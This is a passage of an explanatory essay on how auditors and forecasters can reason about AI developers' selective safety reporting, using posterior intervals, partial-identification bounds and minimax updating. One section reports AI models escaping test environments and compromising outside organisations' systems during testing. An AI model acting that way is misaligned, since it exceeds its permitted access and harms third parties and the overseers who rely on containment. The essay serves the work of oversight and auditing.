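| RAISE Act (New York) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The law doesn't require it |
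| AI Act (EU) | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days | The law doesn't require it |

Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers and deployers of those systems will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities. Mengesha and colleagues note that no authority has to combine or publish the EU reports. They describe the two American laws as even narrower, covering only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

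CalMatters (2025) reports that members of the public can't obtain California's incident reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can receive them, possibly with trade secrets removed. The yearly summary will be anonymous and aggregated, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A total might still be informative, but outsiders won't be able to match the incidents it counts with those in public databases, so they can't use capture-recapture.

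A new reporting duty changes the share of incidents that developers report, so counts from before and after it are not comparable. If an analyst combined voluntary reports from before the duty with compulsory ones from after it, the count could jump from 20 to 60 while incidents fell, as in the first example. One remedy is to keep counting the old way for a while. If the old sources still caught 10% of incidents in the second year, they would yield 12 reports, and the fall from 20 to 12 would correctly show a 40% drop in incidents.

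This remedy fails if the duty also affects the old sources. A developer that has reported an incident confidentially to a regulator may see less reason to announce it, so public reports could fall even if incidents did not. If the definitions also differ, the analyst should compare only incidents that meet both. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that members of the public in New York will also be able to report incidents. The number of reports there may therefore depend partly on how many people know about the scheme.

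### Developers that look harder

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced that its models had compromised the systems of three organisations during testing, Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The review found three incidents, involving six runs. The earliest incident dated from April, Willison (2026) points out.

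Anthropic's public count thus went from zero to three within days because it had detected the incidents, at least one of which was already three months old. A competitor with the same three incidents might still have a count of zero if it had not searched. Suppose such a company learns of an incident only when an outsider complains, which happens 10% of the time. It would then have a 73% chance (0.9³) of learning of none of the three. So if it has announced no incidents, that is only weak evidence that it has had none.

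Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts and reported four incidents, apparently including the first three, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The small increase suggests that the first search had found most of what such a search can find. But Anthropic also mentions a separate incident that Britain's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and it has given METR access to transcripts and employees for an independent investigation.

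A small spot check would be a poor substitute for these searches. In Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500 was affected, so an auditor who examined 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing an affected one.

Searching for incidents and disclosing them can also be costly for a developer. Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over these incidents. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission says it has so far only requested information and is assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Commission can apply the Act to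 incidents that happened during testing.

Lawsuits create a similar problem. McGregor (2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies know the most about their own failures but are reluctant to document them, because people suing the company could obtain the records. Developers may therefore search less for failures, as well as report less of what they find. If they announce fewer escapes from test environments in 2027, the environments may have become more secure, or developers may have stopped looking for escapes.

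## What can an auditor conclude when almost nothing is known about the reporting rule?

The methods for correcting published results need some information about selection, such as the share of results that were published. An auditor who lacks even that can still calculate, for each reporting rule that seems possible, the probability that a model is safe, and then give the lowest and highest of these probabilities. The range between them is the posterior interval.

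### The range over every rule

Return to the model that takes five tests. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and a hazardous one with probability 0.5, and the prior probability of safety is 1/2. The developer either says, truthfully, that the model passed a test, or says nothing. Suppose this choice may depend in any way on the number of passes. Let qₖ be the probability that the developer makes the announcement after k passes, and let Sₖ and Hₖ be the probabilities that a safe and a hazardous model pass exactly k tests. Then

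P(safe | announcement) = Σ qₖSₖ / Σ qₖ(Sₖ + Hₖ)

where the sums run from one pass to five. This is a weighted average of the probabilities that the auditor would reach after learning the exact number of passes, which are 0.003, 0.03, 0.19, 0.68 and 0.95. The weights depend on the rule, so the answer can lie anywhere from 0.003 to 0.95. It is 0.003 if the developer makes the announcement only after exactly one pass, and 0.95 if it does so only after five.

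Silence gives a slightly different range because a developer whose model passed nothing has to stay silent. The probability of safety is lowest, at 0.0003, if the developer announces every pass it can. It is highest if the developer stays silent after five passes and speaks after one to four. Silence then means either no passes or five, and the probability is

(0.00001 + 0.59049) / (0.00001 + 0.59049 + 0.03125 + 0.03125) = 0.90

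Both intervals contain the prior of 1/2. The auditor started with a single probability and ends with a wide range, whatever the developer does. This is called dilation, and it seems odd that new information should always make the auditor less certain.

The oddity disappears if we look at one rule at a time. Under the rule that requires five passes, the probability of safety is 0.95 after an announcement and 0.30 after silence. Under the rule that requires exactly one pass, it is 0.003 after an announcement and 0.54 after silence. For each rule, the two probabilities average to 1/2 when weighted by how often the auditor would encounter an announcement or silence. An announcement therefore raises the probability of safety under the first rule and lowers it under the second, and the auditor doesn't know which rule applies.

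The philosopher Roger White has argued that dilation is a sign of a defective theory, an objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* discusses at length. White relies on the principle that your opinion today should match the one you expect to have tomorrow, which seems to imply that an auditor who knows a wide interval is coming should adopt it already. The usual reply compares the interval to a committee whose members each hold a precise opinion. Every member satisfies White's principle, but they disagree about what the message means. The interval after an announcement may therefore look like the interval after silence, even though the member who gives 0.95 in the first case is not the one who gives 0.90 in the second.

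### Adding monotone reporting

The auditor may be willing to assume that more passes never make the developer less likely to make the announcement. Under this assumption, called monotone reporting, q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ q₃, and so on. Every such rule is a mixture of simple rules that require some minimum number of passes, so the auditor only needs to check the simple rules.

| Minimum number of passes for an announcement | Probability of safety after an announcement | Probability of safety after silence |
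|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| The developer never makes one | – | 0.50 |

The posterior interval is now 0.51 to 0.95 after an announcement and 0.0003 to 0.50 after silence. An announcement can only raise the probability of safety, and silence can't raise it. With one added assumption, the auditor can again tell which way the evidence points, but its strength remains very uncertain.

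An announcement is evidence of safety because safe models tend to pass more tests. Whatever minimum number of passes the developer requires before announcing, a safe model is more likely than a hazardous one to reach it, so the likelihood ratio for an announcement is above 1. The auditor doesn't need to know the minimum, or even whether the developer applies it consistently.

The auditor still needs to know roughly how many tests there were. With ten tests instead of five, the interval after an announcement is 0.5002 to 0.997 if reporting is monotone. Without assuming monotone reporting, the lower end falls to about one in a million.

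The assumption of monotone reporting fails if the developer wants the model to look dangerous. It can also fail if the developer wants the model to look safe but could say something stronger when results are better. Suppose developers with four or five passes give the exact number, while those with one to three say only that the model passed a test. After hearing the vague statement, an auditor should put the probability that the model is safe at 0.09, far below the interval of 0.51 to 0.95. These developers report good results more readily than bad ones, but they don't use the vague statement for their best results. An auditor should therefore ask what a developer with excellent results would have said. If it would have said something stronger, the auditor shouldn't assume monotone reporting for the weaker statement.

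The auditor can instead assume a limit on how selective the developer is, without assuming which results it prefers. Suppose the probability of an announcement varies by at most a factor of two across pass counts from one to five. The interval after an announcement is then 0.38 to 0.62. If the auditor also assumes monotone reporting, the interval is 0.51 to 0.62, which may be narrow enough to act on.

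### Averages with missing parts

Suppose an auditor wants to know a safeguard's average failure rate across ten kinds of attack, weighted equally, but the developer publishes results for only six, with a mean failure rate of 0.1. Those six contribute 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the overall mean. The other four contribute nothing if the safeguard never fails against them, and 0.4 if it always does. The overall mean therefore lies between 0.06 and 0.46.

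The economist Charles Manski proposed this kind of analysis in 1989. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes it as completely agnostic about why data are missing. The width of the range equals the share that is missing, here 0.4. The formula requires only a known minimum and maximum for each missing value, unlike the Copas–Jackson bound for publication bias, which relies on assumptions about normal distributions.

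Measuring the published results more precisely does little to narrow the range. If the developer repeated the six tests with a hundred times as many attacks, the auditor would know the figure of 0.1 more precisely, but the range would still be 0.4 wide. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) makes the general point that only a different and better type of data, such as data with fewer gaps, reduces this kind of problem. If the developer published two more results and the mean of all eight was still 0.1, the range would shrink to between 0.08 and 0.28.

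The auditor could also assume that the four missing results resemble the published six, which would give exactly 0.1. This assumption is the missing-value counterpart of coarsening at random. Manski called the trade-off between the two approaches the law of decreasing credibility, which *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) quotes: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

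Some useful assumptions lie in between. If the missing results are on average at least as bad as the published ones, the overall mean lies between 0.10 and 0.46. If the auditor also knows from similar safeguards that no failure rate is likely to exceed 0.3, the upper limit falls to 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. An auditor who requires a mean below 0.2 could then accept the safeguard, despite knowing nothing else about the missing results.

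Without such assumptions, the range is often too wide to be useful. In 1953, the statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers and gave them up for this reason, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). But an auditor who finds the range too wide still learns that any narrower answer would come from an assumption rather than from the published results.

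### Starting from total ignorance

De Cooman and Zaffalon, in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*, derive the posterior interval from a general theory of betting, which justifies using it when the reporting rule is unknown. In this theory, a person may have one price for buying a bet and a higher one for selling it, and needn't trade at prices in between. The gap represents what the person doesn't know. The prices must be coherent, which means among other things that they can't commit the person to a sure loss.

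De Cooman and Zaffalon list the messages that each state of the world could produce. They assume nothing about how the speaker picks among them, so every set of probabilities for those messages remains possible. They then apply Bayes' rule to each set and keep the lowest and highest resulting probabilities.

If every state compatible with a message could also have led to a different message, then for each of those states, some possible rule produces the message only in that state. Under that rule, the auditor could infer the state from the message with certainty. The posterior interval must therefore cover what the auditor would conclude from knowing each state. This is why the range after an announcement in the five-test example runs from the answer for one pass to the answer for five. After silence, the upper end is 0.90 instead of 0.95 because one state, no passes, can lead only to silence.

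By the same reasoning, when some named results are missing, the auditor can fill the gaps in every possible way, calculate the probability of safety each time, and report the lowest and highest values as an interval. De Cooman and Zaffalon call this the conservative updating rule. If the developer says the model passed tests 1, 2 and 3 and doesn't mention the other two, the model could have passed three, four or five tests, and the interval is 0.19 to 0.95. If the developer reports passes on four named tests, the interval is 0.68 to 0.95. The auditor can then be confident that the evidence favours safety, without assuming anything about the fifth test.

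The rule can also erase strong prior knowledge. In one of de Cooman and Zaffalon's examples, a patient has a 1% chance of having a disease, and the result of a conclusive test is missing. The patient certainly has the disease if laboratories lose only positive results, and certainly doesn't if they lose only negative ones. The interval for the probability of disease is therefore 0 to 1, despite the original 1%.

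The procedure for the five tests assumes that the developer decides what to report based only on the test results. If the developer also takes a worrying internal finding into account, the announcement may be evidence about safety beyond the tests. With no limit on how the developer uses such knowledge, the interval after an announcement is 0 to 1. De Cooman and Zaffalon's solution is to add the internal finding to the model as another result that may be missing, which an auditor can do only after thinking that such a finding might exist.

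In other cases the rule is too cautious. If a developer never publishes the result of a certain test for any model, the auditor should ignore the missing result, but the rule would still require the auditor to try every possible value for it.

*Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (Zaffalon and Miranda, 2014) fixes this by using ordinary conditioning for results that are missing for reasons known to be unrelated to their values, and trying every possible value for the other missing results. Suppose the model passed tests 1, 2 and 3, a server crash destroyed the result of test 4, and nobody has explained the absence of test 5. The auditor can leave out test 4 and consider both possible results for test 5, which gives an interval of 0.54 to 0.91, entirely above the prior. If test 4's absence were also unexplained, the interval would be 0.19 to 0.95, which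 includes the prior.

The auditor could instead model in detail how the developer decides what to publish. De Cooman and Zaffalon describe how Peot and Shachter tried this in medicine. Peot and Shachter noticed that users of diagnostic software tend to enter symptoms that are present and leave out those that are absent, and they built a model of this habit. But de Cooman and Zaffalon argue that such a model can be as complicated as the diagnostic model itself, and may have to be rebuilt for each site that uses the software. A model of one AI company's publication habits would probably transfer just as poorly to another company.

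### The broken safeguard again

De Cooman and Zaffalon apply their method to the Monty Hall puzzle, which has the same structure as the example of three safeguards, one of them broken. When the auditor asks about safeguard 1 and the developer names safeguard 2 as sound, the probability that safeguard 1 is broken lies between 0 and 1/2, so the probability that safeguard 3 is broken lies between 1/2 and 1.

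An auditor who must inspect exactly one safeguard loses nothing by choosing safeguard 3. De Cooman and Zaffalon conclude that neither safeguard 1 nor safeguard 3 is strictly better, because their probabilities are equal if the developer names safeguard 2 whenever it can. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, look at the same intervals and recommend switching without reservation, which here means choosing safeguard 3, because the highest probability for safeguard 1 is no higher than the lowest for safeguard 3. The disagreement is small, since De Cooman and Zaffalon accept that any payment, however tiny, would be enough reason to switch.

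This advice depends on the developer having to answer, but real developers can nearly always decline. A developer that can decline could have decided to name safeguard 2 only when safeguard 1 is broken, or only when safeguard 3 is. Both intervals then become 0 to 1, and the auditor has no reason to prefer either safeguard.

### Other ways to update

The generalised Bayes rule applies Bayes' rule under every possible reporting rule and keeps the extremes. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) notes that researchers have explored alternatives partly because this method tends to cause dilation. Gong and Meng compare it with two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule, which often give much narrower answers.

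Let A be the event that safeguard 1 is broken and B the message that safeguard 2 is sound. Depending on the developer's reporting habits, P(A and B) can be anything from 0 to 1/3, and P(B) anything from 1/3 to 2/3. The generalised Bayes rule divides P(A and B) by P(B) for each possible habit, which gives a range of 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule divides the highest value of P(A and B) by the highest value of P(B), which gives an upper limit of (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. The Geometric rule divides the lowest values instead, which gives a lower limit of 0/(1/3) = 0. Each rule's other limit is 1 minus the result of the same calculation for the event that safeguard 1 is sound. In this example, each rule's two limits are equal, so Dempster's rule gives a single probability of 1/2 and the Geometric rule gives 0.

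| | Generalised Bayes rule | Dempster's rule | Geometric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard 1 is broken, after "2 is sound" | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Safeguard 1 is broken, after "3 is sound" | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model is safe, after an announcement | 0.003 to 0.95 | 0.51 | undefined |
| Model is safe, after silence | 0.0003 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |

The rules that give narrower answers can lead an auditor to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Under Dempster's rule, as under ordinary conditioning, the probability that safeguard 1 is broken rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever safeguard the developer names. An auditor who follows this rule would agree beforehand to sell, for 0.40, a ticket that pays 1 if safeguard 1 is broken. After either answer, the auditor would buy the ticket back for 0.45, losing 0.05. Gong and Meng call this sure loss. The Geometric rule also causes it,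 because the probability falls from 1/3 to 0 whatever the developer says.

Both rules in effect assume the developer has one habit after the first answer and the opposite habit after the second. The generalised Bayes rule never leads to sure loss, which is a strong reason to prefer it.

The upper limits in the table can't both be correct for the same developer, because habits that make the probability 1/2 after one answer make it 0 after the other. So an auditor who collects answers about many safeguards at one company shouldn't assume the worst about each separately.

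Dempster's rule does suit some kinds of information. Gong and Meng use an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, in which a boxer is about to fight a wrestler, we know nothing about either fighter, and somebody tosses a fair coin. A witness then says that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule gives the boxer a 1/2 probability of having won, which is sensible if the coin somehow decided the fight. If the witness just happened to see both events, the generalised Bayes answer, anything from 0 to 1, is more reasonable. A developer's announcement is usually like the second case, because it is one of several things the auditor might have heard rather than a rule that determines how models behave.

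The generalised Bayes rule has another weakness, which philosophers call belief inertia. An auditor who starts with a prior interval of 0 to 1 will keep it forever, even after seeing all five results, because Bayes' rule can't change a prior of exactly 0 or 1. A slightly narrower interval avoids this. If the auditor starts with 0.1 to 0.9 and sees that the model passed all five tests, the interval becomes 0.68 to 0.99. Total ignorance of the model is therefore a much more serious problem for the auditor than total ignorance of the reporting rule.

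### How to choose with an interval

Suppose the auditor can approve a model, allow a limited release or reject it. Approval is worth 10 if the model is safe and −8 if it is hazardous. A limited release is worth 4 if the model is safe and −1 if it is hazardous, and rejection is worth 0 either way. If p is the probability that the model is safe, the expected values are 18p − 8 for approval, 5p − 1 for a limited release and 0 for rejection.

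Worst-case choice picks the option whose lowest expected value over the interval is highest. Maximality, the criterion that de Cooman and Zaffalon use, rules out an option only if another option has a higher expected value at every probability in the interval, so it may leave several options.

| What the auditor hears | Interval | Options left by maximality | Worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
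| Nothing yet | 0.50 | Limited release | Limited release |
| Announcement, any rule possible | 0.003 to 0.95 | All three | Reject |
| Silence, any rule possible | 0.0003 to 0.90 | All three | Reject |
| Announcement, monotone reporting | 0.51 to 0.95 | Approve, limited release | Limited release |
| Silence, monotone reporting | 0.0003 to 0.50 | Limited release, reject | Reject |

If reporting is monotone, maximality rules out rejection after an announcement and rules out full approval after silence. The interval of 0.51 to 0.95 is wide, but it still rules out one of the three options.

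If any rule is possible, an auditor who chooses by the worst case would allow a limited release before hearing from the developer, with an expected value of 1.5. After hearing anything, the same auditor would reject the model. By the auditor's own standards, it would have been better not to listen. This can't happen with precise probabilities, because free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bradley and Steele have shown that part of that result still holds for intervals.

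This trap arises only when the auditor waits for the developer's message and then considers the worst reporting rule for that message alone. The auditor can avoid it by choosing a plan before the message arrives. Always allowing a limited release has an expected value of 1.5 under every reporting rule, because the plan ignores the message and the prior is 1/2. Always rejecting the model has an expected value of 0.

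### Paralysis and convenient doubt

The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that intervals lead to paralysis, because they often leave options that can't be compared. The table has two such cases, in which maximality excludes no options. Defenders of intervals reply that the auditor has no reason to prefer one option in these cases, and that a single number would hide this. That seems right as an account of the evidence, but an auditor who has to decide anyway needs a further criterion, such as worst-case choice, or a stronger assumption about the reporting rule.

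Adam Elga's objection uses two bets, offered one after the other, on a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second does the reverse. Each bet has an expected value between −10 and 15, so refusing either one seems permissible. But anyone who refuses both gives up a certain gain of 5. Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities.

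Chandler replied in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that Elga hadn't established this, since at least one decision rule for intervals does forbid refusing both bets. Sahlin and Weirich made the same point separately, and Elga later acknowledged it. Bradley and Steele defend rules that permit the refusal, and note that the stricter rule gives odd advice in other cases. For an auditor, the safest lesson is to evaluate related decisions together, because two approvals that each look too risky alone may offset each other's risks.

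Total ignorance of the reporting rule doesn't justify ignoring a report. This matters in practice because intervals make it easy to dismiss unwelcome evidence. A company that dislikes a critical review could say that the reviewers might have followed any rule, and carry on as before. But keeping the old opinion in effect assumes that the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is a very specific claim about the rule. In the five-test example, an auditor who considers every rule possible can't stay at 1/2 after an announcement, and has to take seriously probabilities as low as 0.003 and as high as 0.95.

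People can abuse the method by allowing every possible rule for reports they dislike and only favourable rules for the rest. An auditor can guard against this by writing down the permitted rules before reading the report and applying them to every developer in a similar position. If later information about a developer's habits eliminates some of these rules, the interval can shrink but never move outside its earlier limits. If the original list included every rule the developer might have used, the auditor will never have to retract the interval, although the decision based on it may change.

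## How can a forecaster give a single probability?

A posterior interval of 0.51 to 0.95 is little help to someone who has to enter one number in a forecasting competition or price an insurance policy. A forecaster who doesn't know the reporting rule can get a single number in two main ways. The first is to give each possible reporting rule a probability and apply Bayes' rule to the whole problem. The second is minimax updating, which means choosing the forecast with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the possible rules.

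### Putting probabilities on the rules

Return to the developer that says only that its model passed a test. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 to rule A (one test, named in advance), 0.4 to rule B (five tests, any pass) and 0.2 to rule C (five tests, all passes). It is tempting to average the posteriors for the three rules:

0.4 × 0.64 + 0.4 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.65

This is wrong. The forecaster should first average the probability of the announcement, separately for safe and hazardous models, and only then apply Bayes' rule:

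- if the model is safe, 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.99999 + 0.2 × 0.59049 = 0.878
- if it is hazardous, 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.96875 + 0.2 × 0.03125 = 0.594

The posterior probability that the model is safe is 0.878/(0.878 + 0.594) = 0.60.

The first answer is too high because it leaves out the announcement's evidence about the rule. A developer following rule C would usually have said nothing, so the announcement makes rule C less likely.

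| Rule | Probability before the announcement | Chance of the announcement | Probability after the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

Averaging the three posteriors with the weights in the last column gives 0.60, as it should.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, give another reason not to average posteriors with the original weights, which is that a forecaster who did so would never learn from experience. With the correct method, the developer's past behaviour changes the weights. Suppose it follows the same rule for all its models, and whether one model is safe has no bearing on the others. If it said nothing about its previous model, it can't be following rule A, and the probability of rule C rises to 0.96. An announcement about the next model then makes the probability that it is safe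 0.89. But if the developer announced a pass for each of its last five models, rule B has a probability of 0.85, and a sixth announcement is weaker evidence, bringing the probability of safety only to 0.52.

### Where the weights come from

Any particular set of weights is hard to defend. Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 instead of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would give an answer of 0.70, and weights of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 would give 0.52.

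The forecaster may also leave out a rule, such as the earlier one under which developers use the vague statement only for one to three passes. Adding this rule with a probability of 1/4, and reducing the other rules' probabilities in proportion, lowers the answer from 0.60 to 0.51.

A forecaster could try to avoid arbitrary choices by using a noninformative prior, which spreads probability evenly over the possibilities. Suppose the chance of an announcement is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1 for a safe model, and likewise for a hazardous one. The first announcement then doesn't change the forecast, because the prior for that chance is the same for both kinds of model.

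Grünwald and Halpern show that such priors can do harm once the forecaster has seen a few past cases. In their example, the forecaster has seen four cases, the messages are unrelated to the truth, and one kind of error is 1.4 times as bad as the other. The forecaster sometimes mistakes a coincidence for a pattern, so their expected loss is more than 10% higher than if they ignored the messages. If the messages had matched the truth perfectly, the forecaster would have done much better using the same prior than ignoring them. Grünwald and Halpern suggest reserving half of the prior probability for the possibility that the messages and the truth are unrelated.

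Statisticians who combine published studies already use priors of this kind. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (2026) describes a method that averages 36 models, which cover nine ways of treating publication bias, including no adjustment. A set of experiments on precognition gave overwhelming evidence that people can sense the future, but adjusting for publication bias removed most of that evidence.

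*An overview of meta-analytic methods for economic research* (2024) finds that averaging in this way reduces error compared with the separate methods. But statisticians who average this way have many published results, and they give the most weight to the selection functions that fit those results best. A forecaster with a single announcement must rely almost entirely on the initial weights.

Averaging over candidate rules can give a confident wrong answer, even with plenty of data, if the true rule isn't among the candidates. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) tests the method on simulated trials in which the chance of publication changed smoothly with the size of the effect. The standard method assumes that this chance changes in jumps, and it did substantially worse than a version that also used information from outside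 the published trials.

In another set of simulations, *Adjusting for Outcome Reporting Bias in Meta-analysis* (2026) varied both the true strength of selection and the strength the analyst assumed. As the gap between them grew, the estimates became more biased and the intervals contained the true value less often. The economics overview cites McShane and colleagues, who advise against using selection models only to get a single corrected estimate and prefer to see how the estimate changes under different forms and degrees of selection. A forecaster who has to submit one number can still make this comparison privately, and should be wary of the number if it changes a lot.

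### Planning for the least helpful reporter

*Robust Probability Updating*, by Van Ommen, Koolen, Feenstra and Grünwald, treats the problem as a game between a reporter and a forecaster, without assigning probabilities to the possible reporting rules. The true state is drawn at random, using prior probabilities that both players know. The reporter sees the state and sends a message that is true of that state. The forecaster sees only the message and gives each state a probability. A loss function scores the forecast against the true state, and the reporter tries to maximize the expected loss.

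Two loss functions are especially common. Logarithmic loss is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the true state. Brier loss sums the squared errors over the states, so it also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the false ones.

The game gives a definite answer in the example of three safeguards, one of them broken, where the auditor asks about safeguard 1 and the developer names one of the other two as sound. Suppose the forecaster gives safeguard 1 the same probability, t, whichever safeguard the developer names. The remaining 1 − t goes to the safeguard that nobody has mentioned. The developer's choice then has no effect on the score, and the expected logarithmic loss is

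1/3 × (−ln t) + 2/3 × (−ln(1 − t))

This is smallest when t is 1/3, so the minimax forecast is 1/3 after either message. If a forecaster gave safeguard 1 a lower probability after one message than after the other, a hostile developer would send that message every time safeguard 1 was broken.

Its expected loss is 0.64, whatever the developer's habits. Ordinary conditioning gives 1/2 after either message, so its expected loss is always ln 2, or 0.69. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the developer's habits can therefore be sure that ordinary conditioning will do worse on average.

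The answer of 1/3 satisfies a condition that van Ommen and colleagues call reverse CAR, under which a state is equally probable after every message compatible with it. CAR itself requires a message to be equally probable in every state compatible with it. When reverse CAR holds, the reporter can't make the true state look less likely by choosing one true message over another. They prove that under logarithmic loss the worst reporting rule for the forecaster always satisfies reverse CAR, with an extra requirement for messages that the reporter never sends. The forecaster's best reply is to give the probabilities that would be correct under that rule.

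The same condition determines the probabilities in the earlier die example, where the speaker reveals either that the roll was between 1 and 4 or that it was between 3 and 6. After "between 1 and 4", the minimax probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. After "between 3 and 6", they are 1/6 each for 3 and 4, and 1/3 each for 5 and 6. These are the correct probabilities if the speaker chooses at random when both messages are true. They also protect a listener who fears that the speaker always prefers one message but doesn't know which, because the expected loss is 1.33 under every reporting rule, compared with 1.39 for ordinary conditioning.

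A forecaster can also reach 1/3 in the safeguards example by putting a prior on a, the probability that the developer names safeguard 2 when safeguard 1 is broken and it has a choice. If the forecaster has no reason to expect a preference for either safeguard, the average value of a is 1/2, and the earlier formula for the probability that safeguard 1 is broken, a/(1 + a), gives 1/3. Van Ommen and colleagues point out that their method always amounts to choosing some prior over the reporter's behaviour. In simple cases like this one, many Bayesians would have chosen the same prior.

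### When the answer depends on the score

Ideally, a probability would not depend on what somebody later uses it for, but minimax forecasts sometimes do. Suppose safeguard 3 has two parts that are equally likely to fail, and the forecaster must also say which part is broken. Under logarithmic loss, the probability that safeguard 1 is broken is still 1/3 after either message. Under Brier loss, it is 0.38 after "safeguard 3 is sound" and 0.28 after "safeguard 2 is sound".

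The answers differ because Brier loss is lower when the probability given to incorrect states is split between two of them than when it is all on one. If safeguard 1 is broken and the forecaster gives it a probability of 1/3 after either message, the developer causes a higher loss by saying that safeguard 3 is sound, because the forecaster then puts the remaining 2/3 on safeguard 2. To protect against this, the forecaster has to give safeguard 1 a higher probability after that message.

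Van Ommen and colleagues identify two kinds of case in which the answer is the same for all reasonably well-behaved loss functions that treat the states alike. In the first, no message leaves more than two states open, as in the original safeguards example. In the second, the messages form a matroid. This means that for any two messages, if we remove from the first a state that the second excludes, we can always replace it with a state that only the second allows and get another message the reporter could have sent. A set of messages that each rule out exactly one state has this property.

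For almost any other set of messages, logarithmic and Brier loss give different answers for at least one prior. The exceptions are sets that contain redundant messages or split into separate problems. A forecaster who expects Brier scoring should therefore use the Brier answer. Logarithmic loss suits somebody who bets repeatedly and reinvests the winnings, because the same forecast then gives the best guaranteed growth whatever the odds.

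### When the best plan is to ignore the message

Sometimes the minimax forecast is the prior. Grünwald and Halpern give the example of a doctor who has to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some neighbourhoods, but the doctor has no idea which. They prove that ignoring the address is the minimax choice if the doctor knows how common each disease is, any connection between address and disease is possible, and the harm from a wrong treatment doesn't depend on the address.

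A doctor who ignores the address and always chooses the treatment that was best to begin with has the same expected loss however address and disease are connected. They might be unrelated, and in that case no plan does better. So no plan that uses the address can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

Grünwald and Halpern (2014) relax the second condition in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*. Not every connection has to be possible, as long as it is possible that there is no connection.

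AI developers usually meet this weaker condition because they can stay silent. In the five-test example, the developer might never announce anything, and nobody can beat a forecast of 0.5 against such a developer. If the developer might instead follow any other rule, 0.5 is the only forecast after an announcement that never does worse than this. If reporting is monotone, the forecast after an announcement that minimizes worst-case loss is 0.51, the bottom of the posterior interval. Minimax updating is therefore much more useful when the developer has to answer, as in the safeguards example, than when it can stay silent.

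A forecaster who stays at 0.5 for this reason follows a policy for limiting losses and makes no claim about how strong the announcement is as evidence. One advantage of the policy is what Grünwald and Halpern call reliability. The forecaster's expected loss is exactly what the forecaster thinks it is, whatever rule the developer follows. This is no longer guaranteed if the loss from a mistake depends on the message, for example because developers make announcements mainly about models they are about to release widely.

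Grünwald and Halpern also explain why the auditor in the earlier example would reject a model no matter what the message was. They describe two games, one in which an adversary chooses the reporting rule before the message arrives and one in which the adversary chooses it after seeing the message. The auditor started with the first game and then switched to the second. The first is closer to real life, since a developer can't change its reporting rule after making the announcement.

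A minimax plan can differ both from ignoring the message and from assuming the worst reporting rule after each message. Suppose the auditor can inspect only one safeguard, has already scheduled safeguard 1, and must pay a small fee to change the appointment. The minimax plan is always to pay the fee and inspect the safeguard that nobody has mentioned, which finds the broken one two times in three. An auditor who ignored the message would keep the appointment and find it one time in three. An auditor who assumed the worst rule after each message would keep or change the appointment with nearly equal probability and find it about half the time.

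The success rate of two in three is based on the assumption that each safeguard is equally likely to be broken. An auditor who doubts this can choose at random which safeguard to ask about. *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle* (2010) shows that the success rate is then at least two in three, whatever the other side does.

### Is the developer really an adversary?

Minimax updating assumes that the reporter wants the forecaster to be wrong. Few developers want that. A company that hopes to sell a model wants people to think the model is safe, and is happy if they are right. Van Ommen and colleagues agree that hostile reporters are rare, and mention companies that want to present their performance in the best light. But they reply that minimax updating's guarantee about expected loss holds whatever the reporter's motives. If a forecaster knows nothing about how the reporter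 chooses messages, any other forecast could lead to a larger expected loss.

They also show that when the answer doesn't depend on the loss function, the forecast stays optimal even if the reporter and the forecaster use different loss functions. But this assumes that the reporter is trying to maximise some measure of the forecaster's error. A developer that wants its model to look safe has a different goal, and knowing this gives the forecaster useful information that minimax updating doesn't use.

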